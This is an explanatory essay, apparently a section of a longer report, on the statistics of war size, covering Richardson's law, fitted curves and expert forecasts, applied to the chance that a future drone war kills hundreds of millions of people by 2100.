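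Such a wide range also puts the average well above the middle estimate, because when errors multiply, the high outcomes lie much further above the middle than the low ones lie below it. With five independent factors of this kind, the average toll is about 3.4 times the middle one, so the middle estimate of 150 million corresponds to an average of around 500 million. The average would be slightly lower because deaths can't exceed the world's population. The same inputs can therefore give answers that differ more than threefold, depending on whether the question is how bad the war would most likely be or how many deaths to expect on average.

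Better data on one factor would still leave a wide range of estimates. For example, if we knew exactly how many drones the two powers would build, four uncertain factors would remain, and the highest estimate of deaths would still be 100 times the lowest.

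## What do the deaths in past wars say about the chance of such a toll?

Researchers can also use past wars to estimate the chance of hundreds of millions of deaths, without having to predict how many drones will be built. They work out what share of those wars reached each size, fit a curve to the results and extend it to wars larger than any on record. One such calculation gives a chance of about 7 percent that a war will cause at least 200 million battle deaths by 2100. The curve fits the wars of the last two centuries fairly well, but there is no data for wars larger than the Second World War, and a modest bend in the curve beyond that size would cut the chance by more than half.

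### Richardson's law

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist who drove an ambulance in the First World War, pioneered this approach using wars between 1820 and 1945. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, restates Richardson's two findings in modern terms. New wars break out at random, with the same chance every year. Their sizes roughly follow a power law, so each time the size doubles, the share of wars at least that large falls by the same factor. The second finding is now called Richardson's law, and it gives the exceedance probability:

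chance that a war kills at least x people = (x ÷ minimum size)^−(α − 1)

The minimum size is the point above which the power law fits, and the formula applies to wars that have already reached it. The exponent α (alpha) measures how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger. If the minimum is 10,000 deaths and α is 1.5, a war that reaches the minimum has a 10 percent chance of killing at least 1 million people and a 1 percent chance of killing at least 100 million.

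The exponent in this formula is α − 1. The exponent α belongs to the density, which is proportional to x^−α and describes how common wars of almost exactly a given size are. Using α in the formula instead, an easy mistake, would give a chance of one in a million for 100 million deaths, which is 10,000 times too low.

Papers also use different notation, which adds to the confusion. In *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb use "alpha" for the exponent of the exceedance probability, which is one less than the α used here. They also report ξ (xi), which equals 1 ÷ (α − 1) in the notation used here. Their ξ of about 1.5 therefore corresponds to an α of 1.67, even though it looks almost identical to Clauset's α of 1.53.

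Published values of α are fairly similar. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (Spagat, van Weezel and colleagues, 2019) gives a range of 1.5 to 1.7 for studies of whole wars. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) reports values between 1.54 and 1.64 for three conflict datasets, and similar values for deaths in earthquakes and storms.

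These values are low enough that a few huge wars account for most of the deaths. If α is 1.5, doubling the size threshold cuts the share of wars that reach it by only about 30 percent, so wars become rarer more slowly than they become deadlier. Clauset illustrates this with an imaginary country where heights follow a power law but the average is the same as in the United States. About 180 million people there would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. A visitor could meet thousands of people, all of them tiny, and badly underestimate the average height.

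### Clauset and the long peace

Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, tested Richardson's findings against 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. The data come from the Correlates of War project, the standard academic source, which counts battle deaths and includes only wars with at least 1,000. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. The largest was the Second World War, with 16,634,907 battle deaths.

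The power law fits the 51 wars that had at least 7,061 battle deaths, with an α of 1.53 ± 0.07. The formula gives a war that reaches this minimum a 1.6 percent chance of growing as large as the Second World War. Only about half of all wars reach the minimum, so the chance for a new war is about 0.9 percent. At the historical rate of about 52 new wars a century, the chance of at least one this large in a century is about 37 percent. Clauset's own figure is 43 percent because he averages over many slightly different curves, and the flatter ones raise the average by more than the steeper ones lower it.

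Clauset then asked whether the period since 1945, often called the "long peace", shows that large wars have become less likely. He counted a war as large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, as a quarter of the 95 wars did.

| Period | Large wars | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 alone | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

The drop in large wars after 1939 could be due to chance. Clauset simulated alternative histories in which wars began in the same years as the real ones but had sizes drawn at random from the historical list. In 62 percent of these histories, there was a stretch of at least 64 years with no more than five large wars. Even the violence of 1914 to 1939 wasn't very unusual, since 11 percent of the histories had at least ten large wars within 27 years.

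The long peace could therefore be luck, but the simulation doesn't show that it is. Large wars are so rare that, Clauset estimates, the postwar pattern would have to last about another 100 years before the data alone could confirm a real change.

Clauset also calculated how long it would take for a war with a billion battle deaths to occur if the historical pattern continued. Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile* reports a 5 percent chance of such a war within 400 years, a 50 percent chance within 1,339 years and a 95 percent chance within about 11,000 years. The formula gives nearly the same answer. About one new war in 1,000 would reach a billion battle deaths, so with a new war every 1.91 years, the average wait would be about 1,900 years. A few very long waits raise that average, so half of all waits would be shorter than about 1,300 years.

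Clauset uses this to test how far back the pattern could go, and told Nautilus that nobody should treat it as a prediction. People have fought wars for much longer than 1,339 years without one that caused a billion battle deaths, so he concludes that the rules of conflict must have changed some time before the 1800s. But fewer than a billion people were alive until about 1800, so such a war was impossible for almost all of that time. The lack of one mainly shows that the formula is flawed, because it puts no upper limit on the size of a war.

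### The average of wars nobody has seen

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, add such a limit. They collected 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015 that each killed at least 3,000 people. Their death counts, which they call "casualties", cover civilians as well as soldiers, and some include deaths from famine. The collection also includes mass killings by a few dictatorships, such as Stalin's.

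Cirillo and Taleb's main concern is that the average death toll of past wars is probably lower than the true average. A type of disaster might kill 1,000 people in almost every year but 10 million once every 1,000 years. A 100-year record would probably miss the huge disaster and give an average of 1,000 deaths a year, when the true average is about 11,000. Wars pose the same problem. Their corrected average, the "shadow mean", allows for huge wars that haven't happened yet.

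An ordinary power law can't provide this average. With an α below 2, the average size of a war is infinite, because ever larger wars keep adding to it faster than they become rarer. In reality no war can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb deal with this in four steps:

1. They scale each death toll to the world's population in 2015, which was 7.2 billion. A conflict that killed 1 percent of humanity counts as 72 million deaths, whenever it happened.
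2. They stretch the scale so that the upper limit moves to infinity. Small tolls hardly change, but 3.6 billion deaths become about 5 billion, and 99 percent of humanity becomes about 33 billion.
3. They fit a curve with a power-law tail to the stretched numbers, which no longer have an upper limit.
4. They convert the curve back to the original scale and calculate its average, which is now finite.

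For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths after scaling, the recorded average is 17.7 million deaths and the shadow mean is 36.9 million, about twice as high. With other cut-offs between 50,000 and 1 million, the shadow mean is 1.9 to 2.9 times the recorded average.

The whole correction comes from wars that have never happened, so it depends on the fitted curve holding for wars that kill nearly everyone. Cirillo and Taleb tested their method thoroughly against errors in the historical record. When they removed conflicts at random, for example, or drew death tolls from between the lowest and highest published estimates, the shape of the tail hardly changed. So the result doesn't depend on one doubtful number, but these tests can't show whether wars far larger than any on record would follow the same curve.

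The time between conflicts is more directly useful:

| Deaths in one conflict | Average gap, actual deaths | Average gap, deaths scaled to 2015 population |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 34 years | 13 years |
| At least 10 million | 133 years | 52 years |
| At least 50 million | 346 years | 104 years |

The gaps between major wars vary so much that a few quiet decades are little evidence of a trend. Cirillo and Taleb therefore agree with Clauset that we can't yet tell from the data whether the world has become more peaceful.

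If deaths are scaled to world population, a toll of 300 million also has precedents much older than the Second World War. By Cirillo and Taleb's middle estimate, the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China would have killed about 390 million people in a world of 7.2 billion. The wars of China's Three Kingdoms period in the third century killed 19 percent of humanity, the highest share in the data, which would be over 1.3 billion people in a world of that size. But the ancient figures are very uncertain. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion come from a fall in the number of people Chinese officials counted for tax, and there may have been fewer officials to count them. Cirillo and Taleb think the true toll could be a tenth of the usual figure. The Three Kingdoms wars lasted at least 60 years, so they are a poor precedent for a single modern war.

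### From one war to the rest of the century

Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, came to similar conclusions about the size of wars in his 2019 book *Only the Dead*. *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), from the university's Mershon Center, describes his view that war isn't declining and that luck explains the absence of another world war. Braumoeller's fitted curve gives a new war a 1 in 200 chance of about 30 million battle deaths, nearly twice the number in the Second World War, and at least a 3 in 10,000 chance of 8 billion battle deaths, or roughly everyone alive.

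Stephen Clare and Rani Martin, who have written about the risk of great-power war, used these figures to estimate the chances of extremely large wars during the rest of the century. If each war has a chance p of reaching a given size, the chance that at least one of n wars reaches it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Assuming one new war every two years until 2100, they estimated a chance of about 18 percent for a war twice as large as the Second World War and 1.2 percent for one that kills everybody.

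The same two points give an estimate for 200 million battle deaths. Between 30 million and 8 billion, the number of deaths rises 267-fold while the chance falls by a factor of about 17. The exponent of the exceedance probability is therefore

ln(0.005 ÷ 0.0003) ÷ ln(8,000 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.50

which corresponds to an α of 1.5. The chance that a new war reaches 200 million is

0.005 × (200 ÷ 30)^−0.50 ≈ 0.0019, or about 0.2 percent

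From the end of 2026 to 2100, one war every two years makes 37 wars, and the chance that at least one of them reaches 200 million is

1 − (1 − 0.0019)^37 ≈ 0.07, or about 7 percent

Clauset's curve gives about 0.23 percent per war and 8 percent for the same 37 wars. Both curves come from the Correlates of War data, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The result is also sensitive to α. The table shows how it changes across the range of α that Spagat and van Weezel's paper gives for published studies, with Clauset's minimum size and the share of wars that reach it held fixed.

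| α | Chance that a new war reaches 200 million battle deaths | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.32% | 11% |
| 1.53 | 0.23% | 8% |
| 1.6 | 0.11% | 4% |
| 1.7 | 0.04% | 1.5% |

When a reader of Significance magazine asked about the chance of a third world war this century, Michael Spagat, an economist who has worked on the statistics of war for years, replied that nobody knows. He declined to give a figure because people cling to numbers, even arbitrary ones. That tendency is a good reason to present the 7 percent figure only with the assumptions behind it.

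### If the tail bends

All these results depend on the power law continuing in a straight line (on a graph with logarithmic scales) far beyond the size of the Second World War. The line might instead bend downward, so that each further doubling in size becomes less likely. In the next table, the chance of 30 million battle deaths is Braumoeller's 1 in 200, but the chance of larger wars falls faster than under the power law.

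| Effect of each doubling above 30 million | 200 million by 2100 | 8 billion by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance falls by about 30% (no bend) | 7% | 1.1% |
| Chance falls by half | 2.7% | 0.07% |
| Chance falls by about 65% | 1.1% | 0.004% |
| Chance falls by three quarters | 0.4% | 0.0003% |

Nobody has observed a war with more than 17 million battle deaths, so we can't tell from data which row is right. A bend in the curve affects the chance of extinction much more than the chance of 200 million deaths, because the curve has to extend much further to reach extinction. Grilo's *Can a war cause human extinction?*, for example, gets far lower estimates than Clare and Martin do.

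Smaller wars don't establish the chance of such a toll either, because curves that give similar odds for ordinary wars can give very different odds for huge ones. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, half of the 565 conflicts killed at least 40,000 people and a quarter killed at least 182,000. A power law can pass through those two points, and so can a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. The power law gives a conflict about a 1 percent chance of killing at least 200 million people, while the lognormal gives less than 0.01 percent.

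Neither curve fits the largest conflicts in the record. For 565 conflicts, this power law predicts about nine as deadly as the Second World War and the lognormal predicts about 0.2, but the record contains one. A careful analysis would fit the large conflicts separately, as Clauset does, but that leaves only a few dozen, so the two world wars strongly influence the result.

Researchers have rarely made this comparison. Martin found seven works that fitted a power law to battle deaths, and only two of them tried other curves. In one, Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman concluded in 2009 that the data gave no reason to prefer a power law to a lognormal. Similar doubts exist in other fields. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024), a review that lists Richardson's law among its examples, notes that recent research has questioned whether power laws are as common as people once thought.

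### Missing wars and missing civilians

The Correlates of War dataset also has gaps. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel point out in *After the Hemoclysm* that for the 19th and early 20th centuries, the dataset includes only wars between states that Britain or France recognised at the time. As a result, it contains no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and none involving China until 1884, so both Opium Wars are missing. These gaps make the 19th century look more peaceful than it was, which hides any later decline in war.

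Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel used another dataset, Project Mars, which lists 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, including civil wars fought between organised armies. They found that such wars broke out much less often after 1950. The result also holds for larger wars, and gets stronger when they divide deaths by the world's population. They connect the change with the Korean War, in which each side tried to conquer the other's half of the country and failed after enormous losses. American and Soviet leaders learned from that war that they could fight limited wars and that trying to overturn the existing order by force was very risky. A University of Oslo analysis of the same battle-death data that Clauset used reached partly different conclusions.

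If wars have become rarer, the estimates for this century should fall roughly in proportion. With half as many wars, the 7 percent chance of 200 million battle deaths would become about 3.5 percent. But rarer wars aren't necessarily smaller, and the evidence that their potential size has declined is weaker than the evidence that their number has.

Better medicine makes battle deaths harder to compare across time, because armies now save many soldiers who would have died of the same wounds in 1850. A modern war can therefore have fewer battle deaths without being less violent. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel count this as part of the real decline in deaths, because the soldiers do survive. The trend toward better survival may have reversed in Ukraine, if Euromaidan Press is right that a growing share of Russian casualties die.

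Leaving out civilians distorts the estimates much more. The Second World War had 16.6 million battle deaths in Clauset's data but killed 70 to 85 million people, four to five times as many. At that ratio, a war with 200 million battle deaths would kill between 840 million and 1 billion people. The imagined war of 300 million deaths would need only about 60 to 70 million battle deaths, and Braumoeller's curve puts the chance of a war of that size by 2100 at about 12 percent. If one civilian died for each soldier, which Clare and Martin give as a rough historical average, the chance of 300 million deaths would be about 8 percent.

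Clauset told Nautilus that he used battle deaths because researchers have measured them fairly consistently for 200 years, while the proportion of civilians among the dead varies from war to war. Battle deaths make sense for studying trends, but they could be the wrong measure for a drone war, because the world's armies have far fewer than 200 million soldiers. If machines replaced soldiers at the front and then attacked cities, the war could kill hundreds of millions of people and still rank below the Second World War in battle deaths.

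### A curve without countries or limits

The power law applies the same odds to every war, whoever is fighting, which leads to strange results. The war in Ukraine had killed roughly 550,000 soldiers by June 2026. On Clauset's curve, about one war in 19 gets that large, and any war that does has about a 4 percent chance of reaching 200 million battle deaths. Russia and Ukraine together have fewer than 200 million inhabitants, so their war could reach that number only by drawing in several other large countries. That is possible, but estimating the chance requires knowledge of alliances and nuclear weapons, which the curve doesn't use. Clare similarly argues that a border clash between China and India is far more worrying than one between Belize and Guatemala.

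Extending Braumoeller's figures without an upper limit on deaths gives each new war a 2 in 10,000 chance of 16 billion battle deaths, about twice the number of people alive. Capping deaths at the world's population, as Cirillo and Taleb do, removes impossible wars but still allows one that kills nearly everyone. Arden Koehler, a critic of Clare's estimate, objected that a war would be unlikely to continue once it had killed 90 percent of humanity. People on remote islands and farms would also be hard to reach and of little military value. This is a strong objection to the 1.2 percent estimate for extinction, but a much weaker one to the estimate for 200 million deaths, which would still leave states, armies and most of the world's people in place.

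### Do large wars limit themselves?

A bend in the curve would be more believable if it had a known cause. Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky argued in 2004 that enormous wars are rarer than a power law predicts, and offered two reasons. As a war draws in more of the population, more people press the government to end it. And states, alliances and weapons are limited in number, while commanders can manage only so many fronts at once, so the largest theoretically possible wars never happen.

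Their statistical evidence is thin because it compares the whole dataset with its 13 largest international wars. The first reason also seems weak for dictatorships, since Germany and Japan fought on in 1944 and 1945 despite terrible losses. The second is more convincing, but we can't tell from it where the limit lies. The Second World War already involved most of the world's great powers and several continents at once.

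A war can become large because it starts with intense fighting, lasts a long time or escalates. To find out which matters most, Clauset, Walter and colleagues divided each year's battle deaths by the previous year's for 299 civil wars and 22 international wars between 1946 and 2008 (*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, 2025).

When Clauset and colleagues simulated wars that kept their initial intensity, they got too few large wars between states. Letting the wars escalate at random gave a much better match to the historical record. In any further year of fighting, there is about a 10 percent chance that the number of deaths roughly doubles or more, and a 1 percent chance that it grows at least tenfold. Declines of the same size are about equally likely.

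A civil war that kills more than about 500 people in a year tends to become less deadly the next year. Possible reasons include war fatigue, international pressure and limits on how many people rebels can recruit. In simulations of a future civil war in China or India, the most common result was about 50,000 battle deaths, and most results fell between 1,000 and 1 million. A conventional civil war is therefore unlikely to kill hundreds of millions of people, though the simulations don't cover massacres of civilians.

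Clauset and colleagues found no such tendency in wars between states, which can raise taxes, conscript soldiers and bring in allies. But the data on those wars cover only 97 year-to-year changes, too few to measure the pattern separately, so the researchers used the civil-war pattern in their simulations. To reproduce the historical sizes, they also made wars in the best-fitting version start 20 times larger than civil wars and escalate twice as often. No war after 1946 came near the size of the world wars, so a limit that took effect only above 20 or 50 million deaths would not show up in these data.

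Braumoeller told 80,000 Hours that researchers study how wars begin but have hardly studied escalation, and that they don't understand well why some wars get so big. Until they do, we can't rule out a bend in the curve or say where it would start.

### Would drones make the tail heavier?

Autonomous drones could weaken both of the limits that Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky describe. A government that loses machines instead of soldiers has less public anger to fear, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue about the start of wars. Software could also help commanders manage more fronts at once. But drones are made in factories, and a large war destroys factories, so the size of the war might be limited by production instead of people.

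Faster escalation could matter even more. Suppose the intensity of a war doubles or halves at each step, with equal chances. After four steps, there is a 6 percent chance that it has grown at least 16-fold. If machines doubled the pace, there would be eight steps in the same time, and the chance would be 14 percent. Fighting would also be more likely to die down quickly, but the rare wars that escalate contribute most of the deaths. Clauset and colleagues' simulations show the same effect, since the version with more frequent escalation matched the largest wars best. No one has measured whether autonomous weapons speed up escalation over months and years, as opposed to individual battlefield decisions.

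More wars would also mean more chances for one to become enormous. If drones doubled the number of wars by 2100 from 37 to 74, the chance of 200 million battle deaths would rise from 7 to 13 percent, provided the additional wars were as likely to grow as the others. They might not be, because many could be clashes between machines that never reach the 1,000 battle deaths needed to count as a war.

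Clare and Martin argue that technology once limited how deadly wars could become and no longer does. In the war of 1864 to 1870 between Paraguay and its neighbours, perhaps more than half of Paraguay's people died, but nobody then had weapons that could threaten all of humanity. Clare and Martin include drones and autonomous systems among the weapons that removed this limit, though nuclear weapons had removed much of it decades earlier. Drones would therefore do little to increase the largest physically possible toll, but they could make very large tolls more likely by giving governments a way to keep killing without deciding to use a nuclear weapon.

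Historical data can't show how much more likely drones make such a toll. The wars in Clauset's data ended before any army had large numbers of armed drones, and none included a nuclear exchange between great powers. The pattern in battle deaths held as machine guns, bombers and missiles arrived, which gives some reason to expect it to hold with drones. But that pattern could continue even if civilian deaths rose sharply.

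## How should expert forecasts and conflicting models be combined?

Models that give similar results for the wars on record can give very different estimates for larger ones. Vasco Grilo, who writes about catastrophic risks, fitted 111 types of curve to yearly war deaths and combined them to estimate the chance of human extinction from war at about 6 in 100 trillion a year. A power law fitted to the same deaths gives about 0.012 percent a year, roughly 2 billion times as much. The estimates differ less for wars that kill hundreds of millions of people, but the result still depends on how they are combined. Combining people's forecasts raises the same problem.

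### How one dataset gives both answers

Grilo's method has five steps:

1. Take the number of combatants who died in wars each year from 1816 to 2014, using the Correlates of War data, and divide it by the world's population.
2. Keep the deadliest tenth of the years, about 20 of them. In these years between 0.015 and 0.15 percent of humanity died as combatants.
3. Fit every type of distribution in SciPy, a widely used programming library, to those years.
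4. Use each fitted curve to calculate the chance of a year in which everyone dies. Grilo assumes that combatants make up half of all war deaths, so this means a year in which half of humanity dies as combatants.
5. Multiply by 10 percent, because only one year in ten belongs to the deadliest tenth, and take the median of the 100 best-fitting curves.

The result is one extinction every 16 trillion years, more than a thousand times the age of the universe.

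The curves agree within the range of the data and diverge beyond it. Extinction would take over 300 times as many deaths as the worst year on record. Under the power law, each doubling of the death toll cuts the chance of reaching it by about 44 percent. Extinction is between 11 and 12 doublings above the toll in the mildest of the 20 years, so the initial 10 percent chance falls to about 0.012 percent. A related curve, the generalised Pareto, can bend downward and end at a maximum number of deaths. In its best fit, that maximum is below extinction, so the chance of extinction is exactly zero. By Grilo's measure, the generalised Pareto explains 99.8 percent of the variation in the data and the power law 99.7 percent. That difference is too small to decide between 0.012 percent and zero.

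The twenty years are also less evidence than they seem, because about half of them probably come from the two world wars. Clauset told Grilo that this measure of fit is unreliable for such data, and that he would first use stricter tests to find which curves are plausible, then combine only those.

### Median or mean?

The mean of the same 100 curves is an extinction risk of about 0.13 percent a year, 20 billion times the median. If that risk continued until 2100, the total chance of extinction would be 9 percent.

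Grilo prefers the median because a single model can dominate the mean. Thirty-three of his models gave yearly risks of no more than about 1 in 10 trillion. Adding a 34th, which gave 0.022 percent, raised the mean to about 0.00065 percent, an increase of nearly eight powers of ten. The mean he reports for the first 33 is slightly higher than the highest value he reports for them, so one of those figures must be wrong, but the error is tiny compared with the increase. Five of his models are also hard to believe because they gave risks of more than 1 percent a year, and at that rate humanity would have had at most a 14 percent chance of surviving the 199 years in the data.

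Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued for something close to the mean. Suppose ten equally good engineers inspect a bridge. Nine say it can't collapse, and one says the chance is 10 percent. If one of the ten is right and nobody knows which, the chance of a collapse is the mean, 1 percent. The median is zero, and it would still be zero if four of the engineers were certain the bridge would fall.

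Greenblatt's reasoning is correct if every model is equally likely to be true. But unlike the ten engineers, SciPy's curves are in the library because statisticians find them useful, and many are variants of one another. Adding five more variants of one curve would shift both the median and the mean, even though nobody had learned anything about war. A better average would give more weight to curves with some theoretical support. Clare thinks this favours the power law, because Braumoeller's work offers reasons to expect one. Grilo answers that any power law must fail for large enough wars, because the number of possible deaths is limited.

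A common compromise is the geometric mean, which multiplies n forecasts together and takes the nth root. In October 2022, seven forecasters estimated the chance that a nuclear weapon would hit London that month. Their answers ranged from 1 percent down to 1 in 100 million. The mean was 0.2 percent, the median 0.1 percent and the geometric mean 0.02 percent. The lowest forecast alone cut the geometric mean fivefold, from 0.1 percent to 0.02 percent. The geometric mean is useless for Grilo's curves, because a single zero makes the result zero.

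### A probability too small to revise

Clare objected that nobody could reasonably revise a number as small as Grilo's. Raising it from 1 in 16 trillion to just 1 in 100,000 a year would take evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by about 160 million. Seeing a coin land heads 27 times in a row would be about equally strong evidence that it has two heads. Yet Clare could cite some 12,000 nuclear warheads, research on biological weapons, and a war between a nuclear power and a country armed by NATO as evidence of a higher risk.

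Grilo replied that his figure describes what past wars suggest and isn't his best guess, and that people have poor intuitions about tiny probabilities. Treating the figure as a summary of past wars makes it easier to defend but less useful, since readers still need to know how far their own estimates should differ from it. Another critic noted that the same method, applied to deaths from asteroids over the past 200 years, would imply almost no chance of an impact that kills a billion people. Other evidence shows that such impacts can happen.

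Grilo's better argument against the power law was that it gives 0.012 percent only if a year of war that kills a tenth of humanity has about a 15 percent chance of killing everyone. Clare found this framing persuasive. He had already conceded that his estimate of about 1 percent for the century was too high, and now suggested that it might be ten times too high.

The disagreement shrinks for smaller wars. In a follow-up, *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), Grilo repeated the analysis with data from 1400 to 2000 that include civilians.

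| Share of humanity killed in one year | Median of all curves | Mean of all curves | Power law | Generalised Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| At least 10% | 0 | 0.7% | practically 0 | 0.2% |

The four estimates of the yearly chance of a war killing 1 percent of humanity, or 83 million people today, differ less than fourfold. For 10 percent, they differ widely. The power law gave a higher risk than the generalised Pareto in the first dataset but gives a lower one here, so the choice of data matters as much as the choice of curve.

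A war that killed 300 million people over five years would kill about 0.7 percent of humanity a year, less than the 0.99 percent killed in the worst year in these data. But Grilo had first corrected the data for missing wars, which multiplied the deaths recorded for 1630 by almost 12. Peter Brecke, the historian of conflict who supplied the correction, described it as little better than a wild guess. Grilo now puts less trust in fitting 111 curves and more in power laws fitted only to the deadliest years, which again make extinction astronomically unlikely.

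### What forecasters expect

Forecasters can consider things that curves leave out, such as alliances and new weapons. The largest test of their views on such risks is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, about half of them specialists and half "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. They estimated the chance that various causes would kill more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100.

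| Cause | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Artificial intelligence | 2% | 12% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% |

These figures are medians, and the nuclear figure for specialists comes from only 13 people. A tenth of humanity is about 830 million, nearly three times the 300 million killed in the imagined drone war, so the chance of at least 300 million deaths should be somewhat higher.

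Participants disagreed about which base rate to start from. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, most put the base rate of nuclear catastrophe at zero, because the bombs dropped on Japan killed far less than 10 percent of humanity. Others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team found that such choices could change the answer tenfold or more. Some used the "rule of three", by which an event that hasn't happened in n years probably has a yearly chance below 3 ÷ n. For 77 years, that gives an upper limit of about 4 percent a year.

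Historical evidence is of little use for estimating the chance of crossing so high a threshold. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* doubts that any recorded event would qualify, since the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* nevertheless estimates that catastrophes that quickly kill 10 percent of people happen about once every five centuries, which would put the chance of one by 2100 at about 14 percent.

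The specialists and superforecasters argued for months but barely changed each other's minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect to be proved wrong soon. Selection may also explain some of the gap. About 42 percent of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes these risks very seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

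By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that specialists and superforecasters had been about equally accurate, and that forecasters' accuracy had no clear relationship with their beliefs about long-term risk. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and specialists 8.6 percent. Their estimates of AI risk come from the same period and deserve less trust than their estimates of nuclear risk.

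The median forecast of all participants was much more accurate than a typical individual's. This supports using the median for ordinary questions. But many of the questions asked about unlikely events that then didn't happen, and a method that underestimates the chance of rare disasters will score well on such questions until a disaster occurs.

Other forecasts show how unstable these estimates are. In *Can humanity achieve century nuclear peace*, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, and specialists gave 5 percent. The tournament's superforecasters had given 1.8 percent by 2050 for a toll about 80 times larger. The extra five years can't explain why they gave the far worse event a higher probability.

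Forecasts on the public site Metaculus are inconsistent in a similar way. In August 2025 the 398 people who had answered Tamay's question *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018) put the chance of such a fall within a five-year period at 35 percent. Answers to Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* gave a 26 percent chance that a global catastrophe, if one happened, would be a nuclear war. Multiplying the two gives a 9 percent chance of a catastrophic nuclear war. But *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* lists the site's direct forecast for nuclear war in September 2023, which gave more weight to people with good records, as 2.9 percent. Different people answer each question, and forecasters don't expect to earn points for correctly predicting a global catastrophe.

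The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than the evidence does. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* points out that when the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, the typical answer fell by a factor of a million.

No forecasting site seems to have asked how many people autonomous weapons will kill. Metaculus' 2025 question on autonomous weapons is only about when a G20 country will field lethal AI weapons that need no human in the loop, and the median forecast among its 17 forecasters is May 2031. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 nearly met that description almost five years before that date, though an experimental weapon may not count as fielded. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an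 autonomously operated drone* (2021) was about a single use. A proposed Metaculus question, *Will a rogue Artificial Intelligence system, acting autonomously*, would cover up to a million deaths but exclude those caused by weapons that worked as their owners intended.

The nearest substitute is the October forecasts by Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group with a strong record. Its members gave a 23 percent chance that war would directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. They gave a 12 percent chance that a third world war would kill that many, and a 10 percent chance that AI would. The AI figure combines six forecasts between 1 and 40 percent using a kind of geometric mean. The ordinary mean of those six forecasts is 17 percent.

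### What war games can add

War games, in which people play the two sides and rules or computers decide the results of their moves, can give a rough idea of losses. *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), a CSIS report by Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham, describes 24 runs of a game in which China invades Taiwan. The invasion failed in most runs. About 3,200 American and 10,000 Chinese troops typically died within a few weeks, and the United States usually lost two aircraft carriers.

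The designers could see what the result depended on by changing one assumption at a time. They found, for example, that the United States needed to use its bases in Japan. Neither a power law nor a survey can show such dependence. Players may also try moves that no analyst had thought of.

But the imagined toll of 300 million is over 20,000 times those American and Chinese deaths combined. The games stopped after a few weeks and left out nuclear weapons, so they ended before the stages in which such a war would kill most of its victims. The share of games with a given outcome also isn't the probability of that outcome, because the designers choose which cases to play and the players know that nobody will die.

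### An estimate as a chain

Forecasters can make their reasoning easier to check by splitting it into steps. One Samotsvety member gave superintelligent AI a 40 percent chance of arriving within ten years, then a 70 percent chance of a million AI-related deaths in a year if it did and 20 percent if it didn't:

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

Someone who disagrees with the 40 percent can now say which of the three numbers is wrong.

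A chain of estimates for a drone war needs the chance of a war between great powers, the chance of mass drone use in such a war, and a range of death tolls if both happen. For example, with invented numbers, if the chance of a great-power war by 2100 is 40 percent and the chance of mass drone use in that war is 50 percent, the chance of both is 20 percent.

| Deaths | Chance if both happen | Chance by 2100 | Deaths × chance by 2100 |
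|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 60% | 12% | 0.12 million |
| 10 million | 28% | 5.6% | 0.56 million |
| 100 million | 9% | 1.8% | 1.8 million |
| 300 million | 2.5% | 0.5% | 1.5 million |
| 1 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1 million |
| Total | 100% | 20% | about 5 million |

The most likely toll is zero, because there is an 80 percent chance that no such war happens. If one does, the most likely toll is 1 million. The expected toll, the average over all the possibilities weighted by their chances, is 5 million, or 25 million if the war happens. The two largest tolls account for only 3 percent of the wars but half of the expected deaths. If the chance that a war kills a billion people rose from 0.5 to 2 percent, and the chance of the smallest toll fell by the same amount, the expected toll would increase by 60 percent and the most likely one would not change. A government can therefore plan hospitals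 around the most likely toll of a war, but it needs the expected toll to decide how much to spend on preventing the worst war.

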